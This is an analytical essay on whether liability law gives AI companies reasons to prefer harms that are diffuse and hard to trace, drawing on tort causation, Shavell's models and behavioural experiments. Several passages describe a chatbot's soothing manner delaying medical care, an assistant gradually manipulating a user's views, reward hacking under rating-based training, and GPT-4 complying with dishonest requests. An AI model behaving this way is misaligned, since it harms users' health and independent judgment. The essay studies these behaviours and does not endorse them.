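# Incentives to make AI-caused harm diffuse and hard to attribute

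## What makes a harm traceable to the company that caused it

When a product injures someone, the company that made it usually pays only if somebody can show that the product caused the injury. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, rests on this requirement, which Gifford (2006) calls the oldest and most fundamental principle of tort liability. A harm that nobody can trace may therefore cost the company less than an equal harm that somebody can, which would give companies a reason to prefer products whose failures are hard to trace. Economists and lawyers first studied this incentive in cases of pollution and drugs. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because hundreds of millions of people use the same few systems, and a small fault in one of them can do a little damage to a great many people.

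Suppose a company offers a chatbot for medical advice, and it tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. The user does so and dies, and the conversation remains on the phone and the company's servers. Over the following year, the chatbot's soothing manner makes a million other users slightly slower to see a doctor. Most of them have nothing serious, but a thousand have an illness for which a few days matter, and 110 of those die instead of the 100 who would have died anyway. The delays kill ten times as many people as the overdose, but only the overdose is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

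The overdose is an attributable harm, meaning that someone can show that a particular company's product harmed a particular victim. The delay is a diffuse harm, spread over many people who each lose little or cannot show what caused their loss. It is also a statistical harm, visible only as a higher rate of something that also happens without the product.

### Four obstacles to attribution

That last feature is the hardest obstacle to overcome. People put off seeing doctors long before chatbots existed, so each late diagnosis has many ordinary explanations, whereas a tenfold dose taken minutes after advice to take it has one. Judges know the problem from cases about toxic substances. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), part of a manual for US courts, says that disease, unlike traumatic injury, often raises difficult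 questions of causation. A few poisons leave physical evidence in the individual, which a chatbot's soothing tone does not. Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025), in *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, give the examples of carbon monoxide and lead, which a blood test can reveal. For most chemicals, they write, toxicology rarely offers direct evidence about any one person's disease.

Harm is also harder to trace when it appears late. People exposed to asbestos fall ill at least twenty years later, and often thirty or forty, according to a 1982 article in the Cato Institute's online archive. In that time, witnesses die and companies throw away their files. With software, even a shorter delay can matter, because a chatbot company may replace its model several times between a missed symptom and a death. The problem is worst with accumulative harm, which builds up through repeated use without any single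 event that is clearly harmful. For example, a user who gradually stops calling the doctor has no specific date to put in a legal complaint.

Harm is also harder to trace when several companies contribute to a system. The company whose name is on the medical chatbot may have rented the model from a second firm, bought data from a third and hired a fourth to adjust the system for patients. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes such AI supply chains as growing more complex, often with little documentation of who depends on whom. It adds that different inputs or components can produce the same output, so nobody can reason backward from a bad answer to a unique source. Courts may also spread the blame unevenly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step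 is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty memory or retrieval component is not.

Finally, there may be no record linking the AI system to the harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. The medical chatbot's company may well have saved all of the million conversations, but no line in them is plainly wrong, and nobody recorded alongside them when each user finally saw a doctor. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, observes that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every count of them is a minimum.

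A designer controls only some of this. Engineers can't change how often people ignore a lump or how fast a tumor grows, but they can change which failures remain in the product. A filter that blocks all talk of dosage, for example, would prevent the overdose but not the delay. A company has much more control over the number of parties involved, since it decides what to outsource and whether to disclose whose model it uses. Hopkins and colleagues stress that people built AI supply chains and could build them differently, even though the chains look as if they grew by themselves. The company has almost complete control over record-keeping, including how long to keep conversations, whether to note which version of the model produced each answer, and whether to follow up on what happened to the user. Because there are decent reasons to keep fewer records, above all privacy, a company's motives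 for doing so will be hard to judge.

### What a court needs

Two rules decide when a company that caused harm must pay for it. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks was due. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Liability for defective products mixes the two rules, in proportions that vary by US state.

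Economists like both rules because, in a simple model, both lead companies to take the right amount of care. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. The best *x* for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A strictly liable company pays for its own care and for every accident, so the same *x* minimizes its expected costs. A company under the negligence rule also chooses that *x* if the court sets the standard there, because spending less would make it pay for the harm as well.

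For the overdose, the negligence question is whether a reasonable developer would have built in a check on doses. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. They also wrote in 2024 that courts mostly did not regard software as a product, but that has begun to change. Hilbert reports at least one US decision that treated an entire chatbot as a product, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the European Union's recent Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. Even when the conversation is saved, the company may not have to pay. In the 2026 study, an experiment with mock jurors, blame moved from the AI system to the victim alone in 23 records, or 24%.

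The choice between strict and fault-based liability hardly matters for the delay. Strict liability spares the victim from proving carelessness, but under both rules a company owes nothing for a loss it did not cause, and the ten families cannot prove causation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that legal scholars have found both rules inadequate for AI harms, and the difficulty of proof is a large part of the reason.

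Courts distinguish general causation, the finding that a product can cause a kind of harm and raises its rate in a population, from specific causation, the finding that the product caused a particular person's harm. Proving general causation takes a study, and often nobody has done one. Eaton and colleagues write that recent chemical laws in the US and Europe came about partly because less than 1% of the 60,000 to 75,000 chemicals on the market had gone through a full safety assessment.

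Where studies exist, they usually measure relative risk, the rate of a harm among people exposed to a product divided by the rate among similar people not exposed. Of the thousand seriously ill chatbot users, 110 died, a rate of 0.11. Among a thousand similar patients who never used it, 100 would die, a rate of 0.10. The relative risk is 0.11 / 0.10 = 1.1. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) shows how to convert this ratio into the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure accounts for, by subtracting 1 and dividing the result by the original ratio. Here that gives 9%, the ten extra deaths out of 110. In early studies of British smokers, the death rate from lung cancer was about ten times that of nonsmokers, which gives a share of 90%. Some courts look for a relative risk above 2, the point at which the share passes one half. A smoker's family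 could easily meet that standard, but each of the 110 families can show only a 9% chance that the chatbot made the difference, because the ten deaths it caused can't be told apart from the other hundred.

Green and colleagues warn, though, that drawing conclusions about an individual from group data lies beyond the limits of epidemiology proper, and that courts do it for their own purposes. If a product hastens a death that was coming anyway, as a late diagnosis might, the relative risk understates the chance that the product made a difference. An average can also hide a much higher risk to a minority. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. If the chatbot's extra deaths all occurred among users who mentioned chest pain, a study of those users alone would find a much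 higher ratio, and their families might then have a case. Some harm is diffuse only because nobody has identified the group that suffered it, and identifying those users takes the company's records.

### Costs outside the courtroom

Attribution affects fines and recalls as well as compensation. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule even if no one was hurt, which is one attraction of regulation. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance that an injurer is never sued among four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. But a fine requires a rule that covers the failure, and a rule against lethal doses is much easier to write than one against excessive reassurance. A recall requires someone to identify the product at fault and someone with the power to withdraw it. Hilbert notes that government bodies that test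 AI models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK, cannot order recalls. In principle, fines and recalls could rest on general causation alone, with no named victim, so diffuse harm is less of a barrier to them than to a damages suit.

The press, by contrast, is more likely to cover the overdose. A reporter can write it up in an afternoon by interviewing the family and printing a screenshot, but the delay becomes news only after someone publishes a study.

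In theory, customers could make lawsuits unnecessary. In Shavell's model, buyers who can see how risky each company's product is add the expected loss to the price and choose the product with the lowest total. Companies then take proper care without any threat from the courts. But if buyers know only the average risk across all companies, a company that spends money on safety cannot charge more for it, because nobody can tell its product from the others. Without liability, it therefore spends nothing on safety.

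Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often not worth its cost where market forces and regulation are fairly strong, as they think is true of many widely sold products. On average, getting a dollar to a victim takes more than a dollar in legal expenses. Their argument applies to some extent to the overdose, which would frighten customers away. It applies very little to the delay, because a user who went to the doctor four days late does not know that the chatbot had anything to do with it and so has no reason to switch. The legal expenses also give people with small losses a good reason never to sue.

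### Three claims and three views

The claims that diffuse harm exists, that developers gain from it, and that they choose designs because of that gain each need their own evidence, though it is easy to assume that one follows from another.

Showing that diffuse harm exists requires comparing people who use a product with similar people who do not. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, and Hilbert multiplies this by 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people. Some of them would be ill without ChatGPT, and the figure does not show how many. The two groups also need to be alike in ways that affect the outcome. For example, people who dislike doctors may be more likely to turn to a medical chatbot, and they would go to the clinic late even without it. The company could find out whether its product causes harm by giving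 a less soothing version to a random half of its users, but outsiders usually cannot run that experiment.

Evidence that developers gain from diffuse harm would have to show that a company pays less for it than for the same amount of attributable harm, counting damages, fines and lost sales. It would also have to cover enough years for claims to reach the courts. Many of the asbestos exposures that the 1982 article discusses took place in the 1930s and 1940s and reached the courts only decades later, so anyone who added up the costs in 1950 would have underestimated them.

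The claim about motive is the hardest to establish, because most designs that make harm hard to trace also have other benefits. Deleting old conversations protects privacy, for example, and a soothing chatbot pleases its users. The best evidence would be a case in which companies changed a design after its harms became easier or harder to trace, while its other advantages and disadvantages stayed the same. Internal documents that give the reason for a design would also help. A company can profit from an arrangement it never thought about, so the gain alone doesn't prove motive. Conversely, developers who overestimate how well diffuse harm will stay hidden might choose a design for that purpose and gain nothing from it.

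On the steering view, developers choose less traceable designs because traceable harm costs them more. This view is correct only if that is their motive. On the neglect view, diffuse harm grows unintentionally because nobody measures it. Developers may still gain from it, but the gain does not explain what they build. On the exposure view, developers gain little from hiding diffuse harm because they end up paying for it too. Supporters of this view can already cite the US jury that, as Hilbert reports, awarded damages against Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube.

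## The view that liability pushes developers toward harms no one can trace

The argument for the steering view starts with a company choosing between two designs for the same product. Design A injures 10 people a year, 90% of whom can trace the injury to the company. Design B injures 100 people a year, but only 5% can trace it. If each traced injury costs the company $1 million, it should expect to pay $9 million a year for design A and $5 million for design B. The company therefore does better with design B, which injures ten times as many people, unless that design costs at least $4 million a year more to make or earns that much less.

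A company's expected liability is the number of injuries it causes, times the share that victims can trace to it, times the damages for each traced injury. The company can therefore cut its liability by a tenth either by injuring a tenth fewer people or by lowering the traceable share by a tenth. Only the first benefits other people, but on these assumptions the company will do whichever is cheaper.

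A company that sells design B also has little reason to make it safer later. Preventing one injury saves the company an expected 900,000 dollars under design A but only 50,000 under design B. If a change to design B would cost 60,000 dollars and prevent one injury, a company that considered only its legal costs would reject it, even though the injury does a million dollars of damage. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting hidden harm. If managers rank safety projects by the claims they would avoid, fixes for traceable failures will keep taking priority.

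### Shavell's model of uncertain causation

In practice, victims often have only partial evidence, and a court must decide how likely the company is to have caused the harm. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, worked out how this affects a company's incentives. In his model, the company cares only about money, and an accident may come from either the company or a background cause, which he calls a "natural agent". For example, a lung cancer might be due to a chemical plant or to medical X-rays. Courts usually decide such cases by a threshold rule, under which a defendant that more likely than not caused the harm pays for all of it, and any other defendant pays nothing.

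In Shavell's main example, each accident causes 1,000 in damage. There is a 10% chance of a background accident whatever the company does, and the company's activity adds a 30% chance of another. The activity's expected harm is therefore 300, so it is worthwhile only if the company gains more than that from it. Some accidents clearly come from one source or the other, and the rest are ambiguous. Shavell tries two sets of numbers for the ambiguous share.

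| | Company causes most ambiguous accidents | Background causes most ambiguous accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's accidents that look ambiguous | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| Share of background accidents that look ambiguous | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Chance of an ambiguous accident due to the company | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of an ambiguous accident due to the background | 5% | 7.5% |
| Probability that the company caused a given ambiguous accident | 80% | 44% |
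| Chance of an accident clearly due to the company | 10% | 24% |
| Expected payment under the threshold rule | 350 | 240 |
| Expected payment under proportional liability | 300 | 300 |

When the probability is 80%, the company pays for every ambiguous accident, including those it did not cause. It expects to pay 350, so it might give up an activity that is worth 320 to it and does only 300 of harm. When the probability is 44%, it pays for no ambiguous accidents. Its expected payment falls to 240, so it will go ahead with an activity that is worth 250 to it and does 300 of harm.

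Under proportional liability, the company pays the damage multiplied by the probability that it caused the accident. If the damage is 1,000 and that probability is 80%, the company pays 800 for each ambiguous accident. Such accidents have a 25% chance of happening, so the expected payment for them is 200, and accidents the company clearly caused add 100. If the probability is 44%, the two amounts are 60 and 240. The total is 300 in both cases, which equals the expected harm the company causes.

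The same result holds in general. Let *p* be the chance that the company causes an accident, *n* the chance of a background accident and *L* the loss. Let *a* be the share of the company's accidents that look ambiguous, and *b* the share of background accidents that do. The probability that the company caused an ambiguous accident is then *c* = *pa* / (*pa* + *nb*). Its expected payment is *p*(1 − *a*)*L* for the clear accidents plus (*pa* + *nb*)*cL* for the ambiguous ones. Since (*pa* + *nb*)*c* equals *pa*, the total is *pL*, which does not depend on *a*. A company under this rule therefore gains nothing by making its accidents harder to trace, provided the court estimates the probability correctly.

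Shavell saw several reasons why courts had mostly kept the threshold rule. He suspected that uncertainty about causes was uncommon in ordinary injury cases, though not in environmental and health cases. Proportional liability would also bring more lawsuits, because people with a 20% chance of being right could collect something. More suits would go to trial, and the trials would cost more, because the two sides would have to argue over the exact probability. Many people also think it unfair to make a defendant pay for something it probably did not do. Shavell gave this objection less weight when the defendant is a large company and the penalty is only money.

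He also let the company spend money on safety. In one example, the background risk is 30%, and the company can cut its own risk from 10% to 8%, which reduces the expected harm to other people by 20. Half of the company's accidents look ambiguous, and the threshold rule makes it pay for none of those. The precaution saves the company only 10, so it will refuse to spend 15 on it.

All these results assume strict liability. Under negligence, the problem is smaller, because a company that takes due care is not liable and so gains nothing by hiding its accidents. Shavell found that ambiguity discourages care under negligence only if a careless company has a very good chance of escaping liability. In his example, a precaution costs 18 and prevents 20 of harm, but a company that leaves it out expects to pay only 15. He assumed, however, that courts judge care accurately. A careful company that expects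 courts to make mistakes still has some reason to prefer accidents that nobody can trace.

Two companies can also create ambiguity together. Suppose each gains 75 from an activity that has a 10% risk of causing 1,000 of damage. Both activities do more harm than good, since the expected damage from each is 100. But if both companies go ahead, half of the accidents could have come from either of them. Neither has to pay for those accidents, because each is only 50% likely to have caused them and liability requires more than 50%. Each company therefore expects to pay 50 and makes a profit of 25. A chatbot company and the company whose model it rents might be in this position if nobody can tell whose part of the system failed. Courts sometimes prevent this outcome by shifting the burden of proof to the defendants, as in a case Shavell mentions in which it was unclear which of two hunters had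 fired the harmful shot.

### When the company can choose how ambiguous its accidents look

Shavell takes the share of ambiguous accidents as given, whereas the steering view is about companies that can change it. The following extension, which is not in his paper, lets the company choose the share *s* of its own accidents that look ambiguous. It otherwise keeps the numbers from the right-hand column of the table, including the 7.5% chance of an ambiguous background accident.

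The chance that the company causes an ambiguous accident is 30% times *s*, which is less than the 7.5% chance of a background accident as long as *s* is below 1/4. The company then pays only for its clear accidents, so its expected payment is 300(1 − *s*). That is 300 with no ambiguity and 240 with Shavell's share of 1/5. The payment is lowest, at 225, when *s* is exactly 1/4, where the probability that the company caused an ambiguous accident is 50%, still not more likely than not. If *s* is any higher, the company becomes the likelier cause and has to pay for every ambiguous accident, including the background ones, so its expected payment jumps to 375 and stays there.

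Ambiguity therefore saves the company money only while there are at least as many background cases as cases the company causes. The company can hide only as much harm as there is background harm that looks the same, here 75 out of 300. If the chance of an ambiguous background accident were 30%, the company could make all of its accidents ambiguous and pay nothing. Companies have the strongest incentive to blur the evidence when their product adds a little to a common harm, as the medical chatbot adds to late diagnoses, and they gain very little from it when their product causes a harm that is otherwise rare.

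Above 1/4, the incentive reverses. The company pays 75 for accidents it did not cause and would save that money if it could show which ones they were, so it has a good financial reason to keep detailed records.

### The jump at a doubled risk

Liability jumps in the same way when courts rely on relative risk. Suppose a group of users would have had 1,000 cases of some illness without the product. If the relative risk is 1.9, they have 1,900 cases, 900 of them caused by the product. Each victim has a 47% chance of being one of the 900, so under the threshold rule nobody collects. If the relative risk is 2.1, there are 2,100 cases, 1,100 of them caused by the product. Each victim now has a 52% chance, and the company pays for all 2,100.

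At a million dollars a case, 200 more injuries raise the company's damages from nothing to $2.1 billion. Under proportional liability, they would rise from $900 million to $1.1 billion. A company whose product multiplies the background risk by 2.1 has far too strong a reason to reduce that risk slightly, and at 1.9 it has no legal reason to reduce it further, although the product still makes 900 people ill.

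A company can also lower its product's relative risk without reducing harm, by spreading the same harm across a larger group. If a product causes 100 extra cases in a small group that would have had 50 anyway, the relative risk is 3, and the company pays for all 150. If it causes them in a large group that would have had 1,000 anyway, the relative risk is 1.1, and the company pays for none. The product harms 100 people either way, so the company saves money only because the harm is more diffuse.

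### How far courts insist on a relative risk of 2

In the 1980s, Judge Jack Weinstein gave the legal reason for the threshold in a passage that Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes. He wrote that a government agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, but a court needs a probability of more than 50%. Requiring a relative risk above 2 is a further inference from that standard, and US courts have disagreed about it.

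The demand gained authority in 1994 from the first edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center prepares for judges. Its epidemiology chapter gave a relative risk above 2.0 as the threshold for concluding that an exposure more likely than not caused a person's disease. Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer and critic of the plaintiffs' bar who writes the blog Tortini, reports that defense lawyers quickly embraced this threshold. Some judges did too. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists a 2001 decision in which a federal court in New York excluded expert testimony against Baxter Healthcare, noting that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above 2. It also lists appeals court decisions that rejected or reversed such a test, in 1999 in a case about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and in 2002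 in a case about the Hanford nuclear site.

The current version of the manual, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), guides judges but does not bind them. In Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), Schachtman finds that much of the epidemiology chapter carries over from the 2011 edition, in which Green and colleagues had reservations about the test.

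One of those reservations concerned exposures that only hasten a disease. In *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (Tortini, 2015), Schachtman writes that an influential summary of US tort law made similar claims. He disagrees with them because epidemiologists can calculate a separate relative risk for each period after the exposure began. That would answer the objection if a study had followed enough people for long enough, but such a study is unlikely for a chatbot that changes every few months.

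The fourth edition also covers signature diseases, which do not occur without exposure to a particular substance and so can be attributed to it without a relative risk. One of its examples is asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Because a signature disease has no background cases, a company that causes one cannot plausibly claim that it would have occurred without the exposure. But Schachtman points out in Tortini that doctors often cannot tell asbestosis from other kinds of lung scarring, so some ambiguity remains even here.

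Other courts require much less than a doubled risk. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, cite a 2009 Nebraska decision suggesting that any positive association might be enough to reach a jury if it could reasonably support a causal inference. They also cite a 1984 malpractice case in which the New Jersey Supreme Court let a jury decide whether an increased risk had been a substantial factor in the injury. In their example, carelessness raises the chance of an accident from 40% to 50%, so the probability that it caused a given accident is 20%. Under a strict threshold rule, the careless party therefore pays nothing and has no reason to take care. But they think courts often award full damages if they cannot rule out that carelessness was the cause.

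If they are right, the steering view has the incentive backwards in those courts. The company in the right-hand column of Shavell's table would pay for its ambiguous accidents as well as its clear ones, raising its expected payment from 240 to 375. It would want better evidence about causes, because it would be paying for background accidents. Ambiguity benefits the company only if judges apply the threshold in practice.

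Victims' experts must first be allowed to testify about whether the product can cause the harm at all. Brown (2026) writes in *Aerotoxic Syndrome and the Future of Toxic Tort Law* that defendants routinely challenge the evidence of causation when the science is uncertain, and that judges must exclude unreliable expert opinions. These challenges can end thousands of claims at once, but companies cannot be sure of winning them. In a case about whether taking acetaminophen (the painkiller in Tylenol) during pregnancy causes autism or attention deficit disorder, the trial judge excluded all five of the plaintiffs' causation experts, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*. In July 2026, an appeals court restored three of them but acknowledged that any causal relationship was "quite uncertain", according to Tortini's *Acetaminophen Part 5* (2026), which is highly critical of the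 ruling.

### Harm that comes late, and companies that cannot pay

A company can also escape some of the cost of a harm that victims do trace, if they trace it late enough. Companies discount future payments because money they keep today can earn a return. At 7% a year, a payment of 1 million dollars in thirty years is worth about 131,000 dollars today. If design C injures 50 people a year, and all of them fall ill thirty years later, trace the illness and collect a million dollars each, the company's expected bill is about 6.6 million dollars a year in today's money. That is less than the bill for design A, which injures 10.

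Discounting matters much less over short periods. If a chatbot's harm leads to a payment three years later, a million dollars is still worth about $816,000. For AI products, legal deadlines and the loss of evidence are likely to matter more. Many US states give people only two or three years to sue over a personal injury. That period often starts when the victim discovers the injury or should have discovered it, which protects people with slow diseases but not people who never learn that a product was involved. Some states also set a final deadline, often ten years or a little longer after the product's sale. Unless the state makes an exception, the company then owes nothing for a disease that takes twenty years to appear.

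The people who choose the design may plan even less far ahead than the company does. A manager who stays for five years collects bonuses on the profits from design C and leaves before the claims arrive. Shareholders would object if they could foresee the claims, since the share price ought to fall by the amount the company will eventually owe, but they can only account for harms that somebody has measured.

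Bankruptcy is another limit on what a company pays. Stremitzer and Tabbach model a company that pays the full damage or its remaining assets, whichever is smaller. When its assets are smaller than the damage, it generally takes too little care, because other people bear the rest. But if precautions use money that would otherwise go to the victims, the company is partly spending their money and may even take too much care.

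However, insolvency also limits liability for harm that is easy to trace. Consider a design D with a 1% chance each year of a disaster that does 10 billion dollars of damage. Its expected harm is 100 million dollars a year, the same as for design B. A company with assets of 500 million dollars can pay no more than that, so it expects to pay 5 million dollars a year, also the same as for design B, even though everyone would know who caused the disaster. A small company can therefore escape most of its liability by taking large, obvious risks, and has little need to make harm hard to trace. The steering view fits rich companies better, because they would have to pay for a traced disaster.

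Stremitzer and Tabbach argue that proportional liability for negligence also works better than the alternatives when companies may go bankrupt and courts may misjudge how much care was due. A careless company pays less per accident than it would if it owed full damages, but it may still take more care. They even argue that courts should refuse evidence linking a particular victim to a particular defendant, even when it is free, because without it courts would have to use proportional liability. On this argument, a court needs to know only how much a chatbot raised the risk of harm, not which people it harmed.

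### Would a real company behave this way?

Shavell assumes that companies care only about money. A company that cared about its users for their own sake would choose design A and accept the extra 4 million dollars a year. Concern for reputation, however, will often strengthen the incentive to choose design B, because customers, like courts, can react only to the harm they hear about. Design A produces nine traced injuries a year for reporters to write about, and design B produces five.

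That changes if people learn that the company chose design B because its injuries were hard to trace. An email comparing how often each design's injuries are traced would look terrible to a jury, which might award punitive damages on top of compensation. The company's lawyers would know this, and might advise against writing such emails or even against measuring the harm. Drug companies have had reason to consider this kind of deliberate ignorance.

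The company must also be able to change how traceable its failures are without spoiling the product. For AI, this is at least plausible. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a developer's legal position depends on the technical details of its system, including whether the system only quotes existing text or writes its own. They urge courts to consider the design incentives their rulings create. In one of their examples, an early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. This failure is highly traceable because the statement named him and anyone could save a copy. A developer worried about such cases could stop its model from discussing accusations against named people and do nothing about small errors in the advice the model gives everyone else. The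 example shows how a developer could make its failures less traceable, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so.

Finally, before the product goes on sale, the company must be able to predict how traceable its harm will be. Aiming for a relative risk just below 2 would be foolish, because a later study could easily put the figure at 2.1. A product with a true relative risk of 1.1 is much less likely to cross that threshold, but its maker still cannot know whether researchers will find a badly affected subgroup or a former employee will publish internal data. Design A is cheaper than design B if there is more than about a 4% chance that all of design B's injuries become traceable, which would raise the company's yearly payments from 5 million dollars to 100 million.

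## The rival views: neglect without intent, and liability that catches up

A company can choose between designs A and B on legal grounds only if someone there knows roughly how many people each design injures, and often nobody does. On the neglect view, that ignorance is enough to explain diffuse harm. On the exposure view, a company that compares the two designs' legal costs and picks design B has miscalculated, because its victims, or someone acting for them, will eventually make it pay.

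### Harms that nobody looks for

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the neglect view to AI. They define "trajectory neglect" as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In their example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time could approve them all. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and gradually make the alternatives harder to consider.

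Li and colleagues trace the neglect to three sources. The first is salience, since a tester can show a colleague a dangerous answer, while a user's slow loss of independent judgment leaves no evidence as clear. The second is attribution. If someone grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or loneliness may be why they use it. The third is measurement. Testers can score an answer against a fixed rule, but to study a change in people they have to decide which outcome matters, how long to follow it and what to compare it with.

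Li and colleagues describe a four-week chatbot experiment that illustrates the attribution problem. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but because the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, the experiment could not show whether heavy use was the cause.

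The same problems affect how a company divides its work. Li and colleagues point out that a failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and to assign to a team. That kind of failure gets fixed, but a worry that would take six months of observation to confirm has no obvious place in the queue. In this account, nobody wants the harm, and nobody benefits from overlooking it.

The article is a position paper with no data on how AI developers spend their safety budgets. It also doesn't assume that long use is harmful, and it cites evidence that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. The main objection it considers is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence should match the product's role, so a permanent personal adviser needs much more evidence than a tool for a single task.

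### Why effort follows measurement

Economists have a more general explanation for this kind of neglect. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not measure.

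In a simplified version of their model, a worker spends effort *t*₁ on one task and *t*₂ on another, and the employer pays a bonus of *a*₁ per unit of effort on the first and *a*₂ on the second. If the worker finds the two tasks equally tiring, the cost of effort, *C*, depends only on the total, and the worker chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximize *a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). The worker therefore puts all the effort into the task with the higher bonus. If the employer cannot measure the second task, *a*₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for the first task draws all the effort away from the second. The employer may then do better to pay a flat salary, if the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus and divide the time sensibly.

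Suppose an engineer at the medical chatbot company can either fix failures that users report or study whether the chatbot delays visits to the doctor. Each fix takes four hours and earns a bonus of 100 dollars. Ten hours on the study would cost the engineer 250 dollars in bonuses and produce nothing that the company counts. The engineer might care a lot about patients and still put off the study every week.

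Much like the bonus, liability rewards a company mainly for preventing traceable failures, which brings the neglect view closer to the steering view. But on the neglect view, hard-to-trace failures are still not the company's reason for choosing a design, so diffuse harm grows only as fast as the product does.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy, which is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI company could give the study of slow harms to a separate team on flat salaries. If it already did this for other hard-to-measure work, such as long-term research, but not for slow harms, the omission would look less like an oversight.

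The problem can also arise inside an AI system. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to systems that developers train on a limited set of measures. If developers reward answers that users rate highly but don't measure when those users see a doctor, a chatbot could become more soothing without any engineer deciding that it should.

### Experiments on dispersed costs

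Measuring the harm may not be enough, because people tend to give even a visible, large total little weight when it is spread across many others. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a "decider" chose how many units of a good to provide. The good could benefit the decider, a poorer "receiver" or both, and it cost a group of 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 "payers" money. Deciders provided less when there were four payers instead of one, but increasing the number beyond four made no difference on average.

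In one of the games, each unit earned the decider and the receiver 1 apiece and cost every payer 1. Deciders in the largest groups provided 5.6 units on average, which produced 11.2 in benefits and 179.2 in costs. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that around 65% of people ignored group size in at least some of the situations tested, even though they cared about the other players.

Greed cannot be the whole explanation. *Us and Them* (Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with 383 students in Munich, that included a game in which the decider gained nothing. The students provided 4.98 units out of a possible 10 when there was one payer, and about 3.40 whether there were three, six or forty. With forty payers, this gave the receiver 3.40 tokens and left the group 132.60 tokens worse off. The students knew this, because the screen showed the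 group's total before they chose.

Kesternich and colleagues also ran games in which each unit cost the payers 1.5 tokens in total, however many payers there were. Students provided about 27% more when six people shared that cost than when one person bore it. This is easier to defend, since each person in a group of six loses little. The researchers had expected this from students who care most about the worst-off person.

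The participants were students playing for about 10 euros each, whereas a company can hire analysts to add up the costs. But the students making the decisions faced no lawsuits, so the tendency to overlook dispersed costs does not depend on any legal incentive. A product manager may overlook such costs too, even at a company that would never choose a design to avoid liability.

### Experiments on vague instructions

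People also behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in cents, so they could make more by lying. In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported their own rolls and the others had software do it for them.

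| How the participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the software what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the software | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that training data and the dial would encourage cheating, because people who use them can more plausibly deny that they meant to cheat. They had not expected the drop in honesty among people who wrote explicit rules.

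In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI model. In the die-roll task, they didn't ask the AI to cheat any more often than they asked the person. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests, while people carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may refuse more often.

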